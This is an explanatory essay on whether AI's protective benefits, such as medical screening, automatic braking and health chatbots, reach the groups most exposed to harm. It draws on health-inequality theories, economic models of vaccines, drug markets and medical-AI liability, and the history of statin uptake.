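# Will AI's protective benefits reach the people most exposed to harm?

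## What it means for protection to reach the most exposed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems prevent harm by flagging signs of disease on scans, braking cars when drivers react too slowly, forecasting floods and finding security flaws before attackers do. Companies build many of these tools and sell them to people, hospitals and governments that can pay. The people who face the most harm are often not among those customers, so it is unclear how much of the protection reaches them.

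People now consult chatbots about their health, but less-educated Americans, who die younger, are also less likely to use AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) draws on a national survey of 1,163 US adults, in which 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) reports that in 2005, men aged 25 to 64 with less than twelve years of schooling died at a rate of 821 per 100,000, compared with 249 per 100,000 for men with more than twelve years.

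In the same survey, about 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of white and 9% of Hispanic adults. This complicates the impression that the tool is missing the people who need it most. Parikh and colleagues think the pattern probably reflects more illness and less affordable care, though the samples behind those figures are small. The survey measured use, so it can't show whether a chatbot's answers kept anyone well.

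The *protective benefit* of a tool is the harm it prevents, such as an illness, injury, death or financial loss. *Exposure*, or baseline risk, is how likely a person is to suffer that harm without the tool, and the *most exposed* are the groups with the highest baseline risk. (Parikh and colleagues use "exposure" differently, to mean contact with AI.) *Reach* is the share of a group that has the tool and uses it, so a person who has switched off their flood-warning app doesn't count.

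Some people get protection without buying or choosing anything. A pedestrian is safer when the approaching car can brake by itself, and a very sick patient may see a doctor sooner because the hospital uses triage software the patient has never heard of. Figures on who owns or uses a tool leave out this *spillover protection*. Phelan and colleagues favour similar measures, such as adding folic acid to grain instead of advising people to take supplements, because the benefit does not depend on a person's money or knowledge.

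### Measuring the gap

Two common measures of the gap between groups are the *absolute gap*, which is the difference between their rates of harm, and the *relative gap*, which is the ratio of those rates. The two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a tool halves the rate of a certain harm for anyone who uses it. Group A starts with 10 harms a year per 1,000 people, and 80% of its members use the tool. Group B starts with 30 per 1,000, and 30% use it. Each group's new rate is its starting rate × (1 − the share of members who use the tool × the share of harm it prevents for them). That gives 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 6 per 1,000 for group A and 30 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 25.5 for group B.

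| | Group A, harms per 1,000 | Group B, harms per 1,000 | Relative gap (B ÷ A) | Absolute gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 30 | 3 | 20 |
| 80% reach in A, 30% in B | 6 | 25.5 | 4.25 | 19.5 |
| 80% reach in both | 6 | 18 | 3 | 12 |

The relative gap therefore widened, because group B used to suffer three times as much harm as group A and now suffers 4.25 times as much. The absolute gap narrowed slightly, from 20 to 19.5 harms per 1,000 people. Both groups benefited, with 4.5 harms prevented per 1,000 people in group B and 4 in group A. A company could accurately advertise that group B gained more, and a critic could accurately object that the relative gap grew.

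Suppose the rate of harm is 10 in group A and 30 in group B, and an AI tool that halves the risk for the people it reaches, in either group, reaches 80% of group A. If it reaches a smaller share of group B, the ratio between the two rates rises, and this would be true whatever the baselines. The absolute gap still shrinks as long as the tool reaches more than about 27% of group B (80% × 10/30). So when reach in group B is between 27% and 80%, the ratio rises while the gap shrinks. Below 27%, both worsen. At 20% reach, for example, group B's rate would fall only to 27 while group A's fell to 6, and the gap would grow from 20 to 21.

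Neither measure directly gives the harm that better reach would have prevented, which is arguably the number to care about. With 80% reach, group B's rate would fall to 18 instead of 25.5. Its low reach therefore costs it 7.5 harms per 1,000 people every year, nearly twice the entire benefit to group A. The tool also does more good per user in group B, where 1,000 users avoid 15 harms a year, compared with 5 in group A. (All this assumes that users and non-users within a group start with the same risk. If the more careful members of group B are the ones who take up the tool, it prevents less.)

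Phelan and colleagues call one version of this the "give back effect". Their example is a hypothetical treatment that stops smoking from causing lung cancer or heart disease. Better-off smokers would probably get it first. But the treatment could still narrow the gap in deaths, even the relative gap, because smoking is so much more common among poorer people that it would remove a larger share of their disease.

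### Three theories of who benefits

Unequal reach is an old problem in medicine. Researchers have three well-known general ideas about it, which overlap enough that people sometimes treat them as one.

In *The Inverse Care Law*, Tudor Hart (1971) argued that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most, and that this pattern is stronger where market forces have more influence over care. He was a family doctor in the South Wales mining valleys, where the 1968 death rate was 131% of that for England and Wales. He cited evidence that 80% of doctors' surgeries in mainly working-class areas dated from before 1900, against less than half in middle-class areas. Nearly five times as many doctors in middle-class areas as in working-class areas could send patients for physiotherapy.

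A place where people with greater need get as much good care as others, or more, would count against the first half. On a literal reading, such places exist. Researchers on the University of York's *Global inequality in healthcare* project found that in higher-income countries disadvantaged people receive more care than others, but not enough to match their additional needs. They call this the "disproportionate care law". Tudor Hart's idea still holds if it is about care relative to need, as most people now use it, but that is not quite the law he wrote.

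The second half of the inverse care law, that markets make it worse, is harder to test because it requires comparing health systems. Tudor Hart credited Britain's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) with a massive improvement in care for deprived areas. Yet on his own figures, the share of people in England and Wales living in areas short of doctors rose from 17% to 34% between 1961 and 1967, with the NHS in place. He thought this was because doctors who can choose where to work tend to choose middle-class areas. Blane, Lunan and Mercer (2025) report in *Can we tackle the inverse care law in general practice?* that the most deprived areas of both England and Scotland still have fewer family doctors. Making care free at the point of use evidently doesn't abolish the law. Markets could still make it worse, and *Addressing the inverse care law in Scottish general practice* (2025) describes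 the mismatch between need and care as greatest where patients pay through insurance or fees.

In the nineteenth century, poorer people died younger largely from infections that spread through crowded, unsanitary homes. Rich countries have since nearly eliminated those diseases, but poorer people still die younger, now from heart disease and cancer. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed the theory of fundamental causes in 1995 to explain this pattern. They argued that social position brings *flexible resources*, meaning money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful connections, which people can use against whatever is killing people at the time. For example, rich people can leave town during a cholera epidemic or find a good cardiologist when the threat is heart disease.

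Phelan and colleagues list four features of a fundamental cause. It affects many diseases, it does so through many risk factors, it involves access to resources that help people avoid risks or limit the damage, and its link with health persists because new mechanisms replace old ones. Cancer screening illustrates the last feature. Once screening was invented, money could buy it, which opened a new route from wealth to survival. In *Controlling Disease and Creating Disparities*, Phelan and Link (2005) conclude that our growing ability to control disease, combined with existing inequality, creates the gaps in health.

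Link and Phelan devised the theory to explain why gaps in death rates between the better-off and the worse-off last, so a lasting gap is not evidence for it. The sharper prediction is that gaps should be wide for deaths that people know how to prevent, such as those from lung cancer, and narrow for deaths that nobody can do much about, such as those from brain cancer. Each new advance should also widen the gaps. Tests so far, including some on statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), mostly favour the theory, though *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* found that relative gaps there were no larger for treatable causes of death than for all causes.

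People sometimes want other things more than health. Some well-off diabetics, for instance, neglect their treatment to get ahead at work. Phelan and colleagues, who support the theory, accept that it becomes very hard to refute if researchers bring in such motives only after a prediction fails.

The third idea is about timing. *Explaining trends in inequities* (Victora, Vaughan and colleagues, 2000) proposed the "inverse equity hypothesis" from data on child health in Brazil. Under this hypothesis, a new health programme reaches richer people first, so the ratios between rich and poor get worse. The ratios improve later, as the rich approach the lowest achievable levels of illness and death and poorer people get better access. In the Brazilian data, some ratios worsened over time and others improved, while rich and poor both became healthier in absolute terms, as with groups A and B above.

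India seems to be in the later phase for check-ups during pregnancy. *Assessing progress on the coverage of interventions in the first 1000 days* reports that between 2016 and 2021, the share of women with at least one check-up rose from 58% to 72% in the poorest fifth of households and stayed at 94% in the richest fifth.

The hypothesis covers only programmes that nobody designed with equity in mind, so it would count against the hypothesis if one of these reached the poor first. A programme that was meant to reach the poor first would not count against it. *Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines* describes such a case in Peru, where policy-makers chose to introduce new vaccines in the most vulnerable regions first. A gap that stayed open long after coverage among the rich had levelled off would also count against the hypothesis. But the hypothesis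 doesn't specify how long the gap should last, so a defender can always say it is still early.

The differences between the three matter most for predicting what happens next. Suppose a new AI tool reaches far more of group A than of group B. Tudor Hart would ask who is paying for it, and would expect a smaller gap if the state bought it for everyone. Victora would expect the gap to grow and then close. Link and Phelan could accept that this gap will close, but they would expect another to open with the next tool, as long as group A has more money and knowledge. Phelan and colleagues give an example of a gap that closed and one that lasted. People with more resources got the polio vaccine first, but the United States distributed it so widely that their advantage soon vanished. The Pap test for cervical cancer dates from the 1940s, and its use was still unequal in 2010.

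### Where protection fails to arrive

None of the three theories pins down the stage at which things go wrong. There are roughly three places to look.

Sometimes nobody builds a tool for the group, perhaps because developers expect too little revenue from it. According to *Health Is Still Social*, as of 2006 only 10% of the world's health research funding went to the diseases that made up 90% of the global burden.

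In other cases the tool exists but the most exposed people can't get it. *Technological Innovations and Social Inequalities in Global Health* (Weiss and Eikemo, 2021) describes a home monitor that helps people with diabetes keep their blood sugar steady. Few insurance policies cover it, so most patients have to buy it themselves, and few do.

Finally, people may have the tool and get little from it, because it works badly for them or because they don't use it. The glucose monitor has many functions and depends on extra computer software, so two people with the same need can get very different results. AI tools can also work badly for some people in ways that are harder to see. Parikh and colleagues cite research on algorithms that learned from past health spending and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. In the worked example, if the tool prevented only a quarter of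 harms in group B instead of half, 80% reach would leave the group with 24 harms per 1,000 people instead of 18. An overall average can easily hide this difference, which is why Tugwell, de Savigny and colleagues, in *Applying clinical epidemiological methods to health equity*, want researchers to examine effects across levels of wealth.

The right remedy depends on why protection isn't reaching a group. Subsidizing buyers does nothing at first for a group that has no tool to buy, and giving a tool away won't fix its errors about the people who use it. Publicizing a tool may even widen the gap in protection. *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, a review of public health measures by Lorenc et al., concluded that media campaigns may be especially likely to widen social gaps, whereas providing resources and changing prices or taxes looked promising for narrowing them.

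Two of the three theories sort people by wealth or class, while exposure is about risk. Poverty and risk often go together. In *Applying an equity lens to child health and mortality*, Victora, Wagstaff and colleagues (2003) note that poor children face more health risks, have less resistance to disease and get less care. But not every harm follows that pattern. Before statins were common, richer Americans had higher cholesterol, and polio struck people of all incomes, including President Franklin Roosevelt. Women generally have fewer resources than men but live longer. Age also matters, and Parikh and colleagues found that adults over 60 were among the groups most likely to use AI rarely or never. A heart-attack warning that reached poor 25-year-olds but not rich 75-year-olds would do well by a measure based on poverty, even though it missed the people at greater risk.

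Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI's benefits reach the people most exposed to harm. Economists model which customers a profit-seeking company would serve, and the results depend heavily on their assumptions. The record of earlier advances, such as vaccines and car safety features, covers whole populations over decades, but AI may spread differently. Surveys, insurance claims and audits show who has AI tools now, but rarely whether those tools prevented harm. Randomised trials can measure the harm prevented, at least among the people who agreed to take part. Evidence on subsidies and legal mandates comes from price experiments, programme evaluations and natural experiments, which estimate an effect from a rule change or cut-off that nobody randomised.

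## Economic models of who gets served

Economists who study who will get a new product usually assume a company that maximizes profit, then work out what it would develop, what it would charge and who would buy. Such models can show why a company might pass over the people most exposed to harm even if it has nothing against them, and what would make it serve them. They can't measure how many people AI has protected.

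### Why preventing harm can pay less than treating it

People buy a *preventive*, such as a vaccine, before a harm occurs and a *treatment* afterwards. Many public health advocates suspect that drug companies prefer treatments. Kremer and Snyder, in *Preventives Versus Treatments* (2015), found a reason for such a preference that does not depend on difficult science or short-sighted patients.

Suppose 100 people each have a 19% chance of catching a disease that would do them $100 worth of harm. A company can develop either a vaccine or a cure, and both work perfectly and cost nothing to make. Each person would pay up to $19 for the vaccine (19% of $100), so the company can sell it to everyone and earn $1,900. With the cure, it can charge the roughly 19 people who fall ill $100 each, which also comes to $1,900. Because revenue is the same either way, the company profits more from whichever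 is cheaper to invent, which is also the better choice for society.

Now suppose that 90 of the people have a 10% risk and the other 10 are certain to catch the disease. About 19 people will still fall ill (9 + 10), so the cure still earns $1,900. The vaccine earns only $1,000, because the low-risk people would pay at most $10 for it and the high-risk people at most $100. The company can sell 10 doses at $100 or 100 doses at $10.

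The company doesn't know who is at high risk, so it has to charge everyone the same price. At $10 it collects far less from the 10 high-risk people than they would have paid, and at $100 no one else buys. Once people are ill, their earlier risk no longer matters, and all 19 of them would pay $100.

This can lead the company to make the wrong product. If the cure costs slightly less than $1,900 to develop and the vaccine slightly more than $1,000, the company will choose the cure, although the vaccine would have dealt with the same disease for almost $900 less. If the cure instead costs slightly more than $1,900, the company will develop neither.

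Adding people at lower risk reduces the vaccine's earnings relative to the cure's. Suppose another 900 people each have a 1% risk. Nine of them will fall ill, so the cure earns an extra $900. To sell them the vaccine, the company would have to cut its price to $1, and 1,000 buyers at $1 again make $1,000. Adding another 9,000 people at a risk of 0.1% has the same effect. The vaccine's earnings fall from 53% of the cure's to 36% and then 27%, and the ratio approaches zero as the number of such groups grows.

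In this example, the number of people with at least a given risk is inversely proportional to that risk. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution. Kremer and Snyder prove that a version of it, cut off at both ends, is the worst possible case for a preventive. For any disease, they calculate

ratio of preventive to treatment earnings = 1 − Z × (1 − L)

where Z measures how closely the spread of risk resembles the worst case, from 0 to 1, and L is the lowest ratio possible for a disease that common. L is small for rare diseases and close to 1 for very common ones. If more than 74% of people would catch a disease, the vaccine must earn at least half as much as the cure, however unevenly the risk is spread.

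To see whether this matters in practice, Kremer and Snyder used a US health survey that asked 4,479 people how many sexual partners they had ever had. The average was 12.7, but a few people reported hundreds. If HIV risk rises in proportion to the number of partners, Z is 0.853 and L is 0.136, so an HIV vaccine would earn 1 − 0.853 × (1 − 0.136), or about 26%, of what a treatment would earn. The same method gives about 43% for heart attacks and 55% for HPV, a sexually transmitted infection much more common than HIV.

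In the simple version of the HIV calculation, the company earns most by charging a price that 17% of people would pay. When Kremer and Snyder let the risk per partner vary with sexual orientation, race and sex, the ratio hardly changed, but the company now earned most by charging a much higher price that only a tiny group at very high risk would pay. If every price earns roughly the same, a small change in the data can decide whether a company sells to many people or very few.

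The history of the HIV drug Truvada fits the theory. Its maker won approval to sell it for prevention eight years after winning approval for treatment, and when the paper was written, the maker still earned far more from treatment.

Kremer and Snyder ran a broader test on 58 infectious diseases that US authorities track. They identified those with an obvious high-risk group, including diseases that spread through sex or animal contact and diseases that mainly affect soldiers, hospital patients or people who inject drugs. These diseases were 41 percentage points less likely than the others to have a vaccine, or 37 points after adjusting for the type of organism, how common the disease was and whether it began in childhood. They were about as likely as the others to have a drug. The comparison with drugs is useful because a small or poor market should discourage companies from developing either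 product.

The evidence is fairly thin. The sample is small, and Kremer and Snyder had no data on public subsidies or on how hard each vaccine was to invent. When they left out sexually transmitted infections, the difference between vaccines and drugs was no longer statistically significant.

An earlier paper, *Why Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?* (2003), gives another reason for the bias, though only for infectious diseases. A vaccine slows the spread of a disease, which reduces future demand for the vaccine.

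### When the people at high risk are poor

The example with 100 people assumes that everyone can pay as much as the harm would cost them. The most exposed are therefore the company's best customers, and they go without the vaccine only if no one develops it.

Kremer and Snyder also ran their HIV calculations with differences in income. In the most detailed version, the vaccine's earnings rose from about 27% of the treatment's to 38%. They attribute the rise to a slight tendency for people at higher risk to have lower incomes, which makes the amounts that different people would pay for a vaccine more alike. But their figures imply that the vaccine itself earns a little less than before, about 23% of the value of eliminating the disease instead of 27%. The treatment's share falls further, from all of that value to about 61%, because patients' incomes also differ, which makes the treatment harder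 to price.

A variation on the example shows what this can mean for the most exposed. Suppose the 10 people who are certain to fall ill are poor, and there is a limit to what each could pay to avoid the harm. The other 90 can still pay $100. (These figures are invented.)

| Most that each high-risk person can pay | Vaccine: best price and buyers | Vaccine earns | Cure: best price and buyers | Cure earns |
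|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 to all 100, or $100 to the 10 at high risk | $1,000 | $100 to all 19 who fall ill | $1,900 |
| $15 | $10 to all 100 | $1,000 | $100 to 9 of the 19 | $900 |
| $5 | $10 to the 90 at low risk | $900 | $100 to 9 of the 19 | $900 |

If high-risk people can pay at most $15, the vaccine earns more than the cure and reaches everyone, whereas the cure would reach none of the high-risk people. If they can pay at most $5, neither product reaches them, although they account for 10 of the 19 expected cases. Poverty can therefore remove the bias against prevention while the people most at risk still get neither product.

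### What changes the result

The bias can also run the other way if people learn how badly a disease will affect them only after catching it. About 5% of polio infections cause symptoms, and about 0.5% cause severe nerve damage. Before infection, everyone faces much the same risk and would pay a similar amount for a vaccine. Afterwards, a few people would pay a great deal for a cure and most would pay almost nothing, so the pricing problem applies to the cure. Consistent with this, polio has vaccines but no good drug, though Kremer and Snyder accept that the science may explain why. Cyberattacks may resemble polio, since a business can seldom tell beforehand whether an intrusion will be minor or disastrous.

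The company would also benefit from knowing each person's risk, because it could charge the 10 high-risk people $100 and everyone else $10, and earn the full $1,900 from the vaccine. AI could make this easier by estimating risk from health records. Everyone who could afford their price would be protected, but the people at high risk would pay ten times as much as the others. Laws against such pricing, or resale by people who bought at the lower price, often prevent this.

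Insurers and governments can buy on behalf of everyone, so a company doesn't have to choose between a high price and wide sales. Kremer and Snyder find that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. By the time the buyer and the company negotiate, the company has already spent its research money and can't get it back, so it has to share the gains with the buyer. A company that expects this will still lean towards the product that would earn more on the open market. The buyer can remedy this by committing before the research starts, as donors do with advance market commitments (promises to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a standard).

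### Market size and fixed costs

Developing a product costs mostly the same whether a thousand people use it or a million, so companies favour products with large markets. How strongly they do so is hard to measure, because a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the US population. They recorded the ages of each drug category's users at one point in time, then calculated how much each market would have grown or shrunk as the population aged and incomes changed, whatever the quality of the drugs.

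In the January 2004 version of the paper, a 1% increase in the potential market for a drug category led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs. The number of non-generic drugs tracked the expected size of the market five years ahead, which suggests companies were planning for it. The size of the effect varies between versions. Acemoglu and Linn's 2003 working paper reports 4% to 6% more new drugs of all kinds, and the abstract of the published article says only that the effect was large.

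The theory behind these estimates shows how need and spending come apart. In it, new drugs of a given type arrive at the rate

n = δ(λ − 1)γY − r

or at a rate of zero if this comes out negative. Here δ is how much innovation a dollar of research buys, λ is how much better each new drug is than the last (it also sets the price), γ is the share of income that people spend on the drug, Y is the total income of everyone who needs it, and r is the interest rate. A million people who earn $1,000 a year therefore attract as much research as 20,000 people who earn $50,000. If the group's total income is too low, companies do no research for it at all. The amount of harm that the disease does isn't in the formula, except insofar as it affects what people spend.

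Evidence from US drug approvals can't show how strongly AI companies respond to market size, and it concerns which drugs exist, not who gets them. But AI also has large fixed costs, because someone has to train the system and often adapt it to another language, type of scanner or country's rules. A group can therefore miss out on a good tool even when the basic technology already exists.

### Liability and the accuracy of medical AI

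Within a single product, a company can also spend more on some groups than on others. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, imagine an AI system that advises a doctor choosing between two treatments. Its maker earns a fee each time the doctor consults it. The maker chooses how accurate the system will be for an advantaged group of patients and for a disadvantaged group of the same size or smaller. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group because there is less data on them.

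With no legal pressure, the most profitable accuracy for each group exceeds the 50% expected from a coin toss by the size of the group times the fee, divided by the cost of improving accuracy. The disadvantaged patients again get a less accurate tool because they are a smaller market, even though they need the right treatment just as much.

Since 2024, a US federal rule has barred healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. The rule was still in force in October 2026, though a presidential order has told agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects. Luan and colleagues model the rule as a penalty on the doctor, which applies if the tool is less accurate for disadvantaged patients and she follows a wrong recommendation when treating one of them.

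The doctor consults the tool only when she is unsure what to do. Once a mistake can cost her money, she consults it less often for disadvantaged patients, so the people the rule should protect get less help from AI. The maker loses fees as a result, which gives it more reason to improve accuracy for that group, because a more accurate tool is more useful to the doctor and less risky for her. When the penalty is low, her caution has a larger effect than the maker's response, and use falls as the penalty rises. When the penalty is higher, the maker's response has the larger effect, and use recovers. Above a certain level, the maker switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, and the penalty no longer applies.

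Use by disadvantaged patients falls and then recovers only if the maker's fee is in a middle range. If the fee is low, their use keeps falling until the maker either redesigns the tool or stops serving them. If the fee is high, their use rises from the start.

A law could skip these steps and require equal accuracy. Suppose the two groups are the same size, accuracy is twice as costly to improve for the disadvantaged group, and without the law the maker would choose 80% accuracy for the advantaged group and 65% for the disadvantaged group. Under the law, Luan and colleagues' formulas give 70% for both, so the advantaged group loses 10 points and the disadvantaged group gains 5.

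Even the group for which the tool becomes more accurate can end up worse off. The doctor earns a fee each time she uses the tool, and each use burdens the patient, for example with an extra charge or worry. A more accurate tool leads her to use it in more cases, including some where it helps too little to justify the burden. At some fee levels, both groups end up worse off.

These results are theoretical, and Luan and colleagues have no data on whether doctors or AI companies behave this way. The result that both groups lose also depends on particular combinations of fees, costs and penalties, and nobody has measured how common these are. Luan and colleagues say they are not arguing against regulating unequal accuracy, and they suggest combining accuracy standards with payment rules so that doctors don't earn money from using a tool that doesn't help. They also mention a possible vicious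 circle outside their model, in which doctors use AI less for some patients and later versions then have less data to learn from about those patients.

### Simple tools and demanding ones

Even a tool that works equally well for everyone may benefit some people more than others. Goldman and Lakdawalla explain in *Health Disparities and Medical Technology*, an early version of their work, why new medical technology tends to widen the health gap between more and less educated people. Suppose one person uses two units of health care and another uses one. If the price of a unit falls by $1, the first person gains $2 and the second gains $1. Better-educated people usually earn more and use more care, so they gain more from anything that makes care cheaper or more effective. The argument doesn't depend on why education and health go together, which researchers still dispute.

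New health technology can also reduce the advantage of educated people. Before the typhoid vaccine, people could protect themselves by boiling water, washing vegetables and keeping everything clean, which took time and persistence. If educated people were more likely to make that effort, the vaccine removed their advantage. Diabetes technology can have either effect. A home glucose monitor helps most when patients prick their fingers several times a day and adjust their insulin, while a once-a-day tablet takes little effort.

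Goldman and Lakdawalla tested the idea on two advances. Effective drug combinations for HIV were complicated to take and benefited better-educated patients more. New drugs for high blood pressure, such as beta-blockers, replaced a regime of diet, exercise and weight control. Goldman and Lakdawalla used a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, to compare people in 1966–72 with people of similar age in 1980–86, after the drugs arrived. The education gap in heart disease caused by high blood pressure had narrowed. The gap in high blood pressure itself had also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because the study still counted people as having the condition when drugs were controlling it. The gap did not narrow for unrelated conditions.

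They present these cases as illustrations, and two examples can't settle a general claim about technology. The published version, *A Theory of Health Disparities and Medical Technology* (2005), still argues that complex regimens favour the educated and that simplifying treatment can narrow the gap. But Goldman and Smith (2005), in *Socioeconomic Differences in the Adoption of New Medical Technologies*, followed the spread of two other types of blood pressure drug over 25 years and found no sign that it favoured any education group. These drugs treat the same condition as the beta-blockers, though, so the finding is weak evidence about more demanding products.

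The distinction is useful for AI because some tools work without any effort from the person they protect. Automatic braking is among the simplest of these. A health chatbot is harder to classify. It may spare people the work of finding and reading medical advice, which would help those who were worst at it. But people benefit more from it if they can describe their symptoms well, spot a bad answer and get to a doctor afterwards.

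### Who pays, and what they gain

In most of these models, the person at risk pays for their own protection. With AI, someone else often pays, and that payer may gain a lot or nothing when a high-risk person stays safe.

Some patients pay directly for AI screening. RadNet, a US chain of imaging centres, introduced an optional AI review of mammograms in late 2022 for $60 and later cut the price to $40, as Luan and colleagues describe. Patients have the strongest reason to want their cancer found, but the women who can spare $40 and are worried enough to spend it may not be those at highest risk.

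Hospitals buy AI to save staff time, avoid lawsuits or bring in revenue. If insurers pay a hospital for each treatment, preventing an illness can cost it money. Software that finds extra items to bill pays for itself much sooner than software that prevents falls. A hospital that receives a fixed sum per patient, or pays a penalty for avoidable complications, has a stronger incentive to protect the patients most likely to get worse. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, may have the most harm to prevent and the least money to prevent it.

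Insurers look like ideal buyers of protective AI because they pay for the harm it could prevent. Suppose a stroke costs an insurer $10,000, and an AI monitoring service costs $30 a year per person and prevents half of all strokes. The service saves the insurer an average of $100 a year in stroke costs for a member with a 2% annual risk, and $10 for a member with a 0.2% risk. The insurer should therefore buy it only for the higher-risk member, which fits the aim of protecting the people most exposed to harm.

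Two things can weaken an insurer's incentive to pay for a tool that prevents strokes. First, the saving may come too late. If the tool prevents a stroke ten years from now and members typically leave after three, another insurer gets the benefit. Second, an insurer may not want high-risk members. Offering the best stroke service in the country would attract people who are likely to have strokes, and the insurer would lose money on them unless it could charge them more or received extra money for covering them.

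Carmakers sell to drivers, who will pay for automatic braking that protects the car and the people in it, but probably less for a system that is good at spotting a pedestrian on an unlit road. The pedestrian may be the most exposed person in the encounter but isn't involved in the sale. Any protection pedestrians get is a by-product of what drivers want, unless a law or a safety rating gives carmakers a reason to provide it.

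When advertising pays for a free AI service, advertisers are buying attention and future sales, so they gain nothing in particular when a user avoids an illness or a scam. They will usually pay more to reach a healthy rich person than a sick poor one. The company running the service may still offer it to both, since turning people away earns it nothing. The service is more likely to differ in quality, because the company has little reason to improve its answers in a language whose speakers attract few advertisers.

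Governments have the broadest reasons to pay. They bear many of the costs of illness and disaster and lose tax revenue when people can't work. They are also the obvious buyers of flood warnings, which are hard to sell to individuals because anyone who gets one can tell the neighbours. But state funding doesn't guarantee that care goes where people need it most, as Britain's NHS shows. The countries with the most exposed people also tend to have the least public money.

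Private investors often fund AI development, regardless of who pays to use the AI. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argue that private funders of medical research want quick returns, and that studies on short timetables leave out long-term effects on patients. The paper doesn't measure how much this changes what companies build. If the argument is right, the pressure for quick returns would disadvantage prevention most, because prevention often takes years to show results.

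### Reasons to expect wider reach

There is a serious case that these models are too pessimistic about AI, based largely on cost. Once a company has trained an AI system, serving one more user costs it very little, whereas every extra dose of a drug must be manufactured and every extra patient needs a doctor's time.

However, low costs allow low prices but don't guarantee them. Kremer and Snyder's vaccine costs nothing to make, yet the company may still charge $100 for it and leave out 90 people, because a company with no rivals charges what people will pay. Competition can push prices down, perhaps strongly where several companies sell similar chatbots. It has less effect on the price of a tool that only one company finds worth developing, such as a system for detecting a rare disease.

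A company can also sell a better version to people who can pay and give away a basic one, which lets it reach the rest without cutting its main price. The free version has to be noticeably worse or nobody would pay, so people without money get the weaker tool. But in the earlier example, a tool that reached 80% of group B left slightly less harm than one twice as effective that reached only 30%. A mediocre free tool can therefore protect more people than a good one that few can afford, provided the people at high risk use it and it doesn't mislead them.

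The software may also be the cheapest part of the protection. An AI system can examine a retinal photograph for almost nothing, but somebody has to own the camera, take the picture and treat anyone found to have eye disease. Google and local partners plan to provide six million AI-supported eye screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, free to patients. *Beyond Ethics* (Unnikrishnan, Guerra Adames and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that medical AI can grow by serving people whom existing services miss. The plan shows that a large company is willing to reach such patients, but not that doing so is profitable, since someone other than the patient is covering the cost.

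Unnikrishnan and colleagues argue more broadly that designing for neglected groups is profitable. They note that audiobooks began in 1934 as a service for people with visual impairments and are now an $8.1 billion market, most of whose customers have no disability. Similarly, 26% of college students use text-to-speech tools, although only 5% have learning disabilities that require assistive technology. For medical AI, they suggest four sources of profit: new markets, fewer lawsuits and costly repairs, better performance in unfamiliar settings, and an advantage in attracting staff and winning over doctors.

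Some of this is plausible, since a tool that works with poor cameras and varied patients should be easier to sell in a new country. But audiobooks and text-to-speech were picked as examples after they had succeeded, and the paper doesn't count the inclusive products that never found a wider market. It also doesn't compare the returns of companies that designed for neglected groups with those of companies that didn't. It estimates that thorough bias testing adds 16% to 18% to basic development costs, and compares this with failures such as IBM's Watson Health, which reportedly lost over $3 billion. Watson's troubles went well beyond bias, so the comparison overstates what bias testing alone would save.

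The paper's most persuasive case is the algorithm mentioned earlier that underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers who found the problem simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the bias was gone, which raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Here, a fairer tool would also be better at finding the people who most need help. But the gain would go to the patients, and Unnikrishnan and colleagues don't estimate what it would be worth to the seller.

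## How earlier medical and safety advances spread

Economic models predict who will get a protection, while records of earlier drugs, water systems and car safety features show who actually got one. Nobody randomised access to these protections, so the records are better evidence that gaps in access arose than of what caused them.

### Statins and the cholesterol gap

In the late 1970s richer Americans had higher cholesterol than poorer ones, probably because they could afford more red meat, butter and eggs. Statins went on sale in the late 1980s, and by the early 2000s richer Americans had the lower cholesterol. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale traced this reversal through three waves of a US government health survey, from 1976–80, 1988–94 and 1999–2004.

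Cholesterol fell twice as much among the wealthy as among the poor, according to Medical Xpress' *Use of statins favors the wealthy, creating new social disparities in cholesterol* (2009). The wealthiest group was also 70% more likely than the poorest to be taking a statin, according to Fox News' *Statins creating a social gap in cholesterol levels*. High cholesterol still became less common overall, falling from 28% to 17% among women and from 25% to 17% among men between the first wave and the last.

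Chang said the findings supported the idea that statins were partly responsible, but did not prove it. Each survey wave included different people, and diets changed over the same years. Statins also affect a population's average less than they affect the people who take them, because most people don't take them.

Kypridemos, Bandosz and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol*, estimated what cholesterol in England would have been without statins. For each statin user in a national survey, they calculated how much the mix of statins that pharmacies dispensed would have lowered that person's cholesterol, and added that amount back. Between 1991–92 and 2011–12, the share of adults on statins rose from about 0.5% to 13.2%, and average cholesterol fell from 5.86 to 5.17 millimoles per litre. Statins accounted for about a third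 of the fall, and other causes, mainly diet, accounted for the rest.

In England, the drugs contributed more to the fall among women in deprived areas than among women in affluent ones, and about equally among men regardless of deprivation. The same type of drug, taken in the same way, therefore went with a widening gap between richer and poorer people in the United States but not in England. At the time, England's National Health Service charged patients under £8 for a prescription and nothing if they were over 60, whereas American patients faced brand-name prices and often had no insurance.

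The English result is uncertain because the two surveys measured social position differently, and Kypridemos and colleagues had to assume that cholesterol did not vary with deprivation in 1991–92. An equal contribution also falls short of care in proportion to need, since people in deprived areas have more heart disease.

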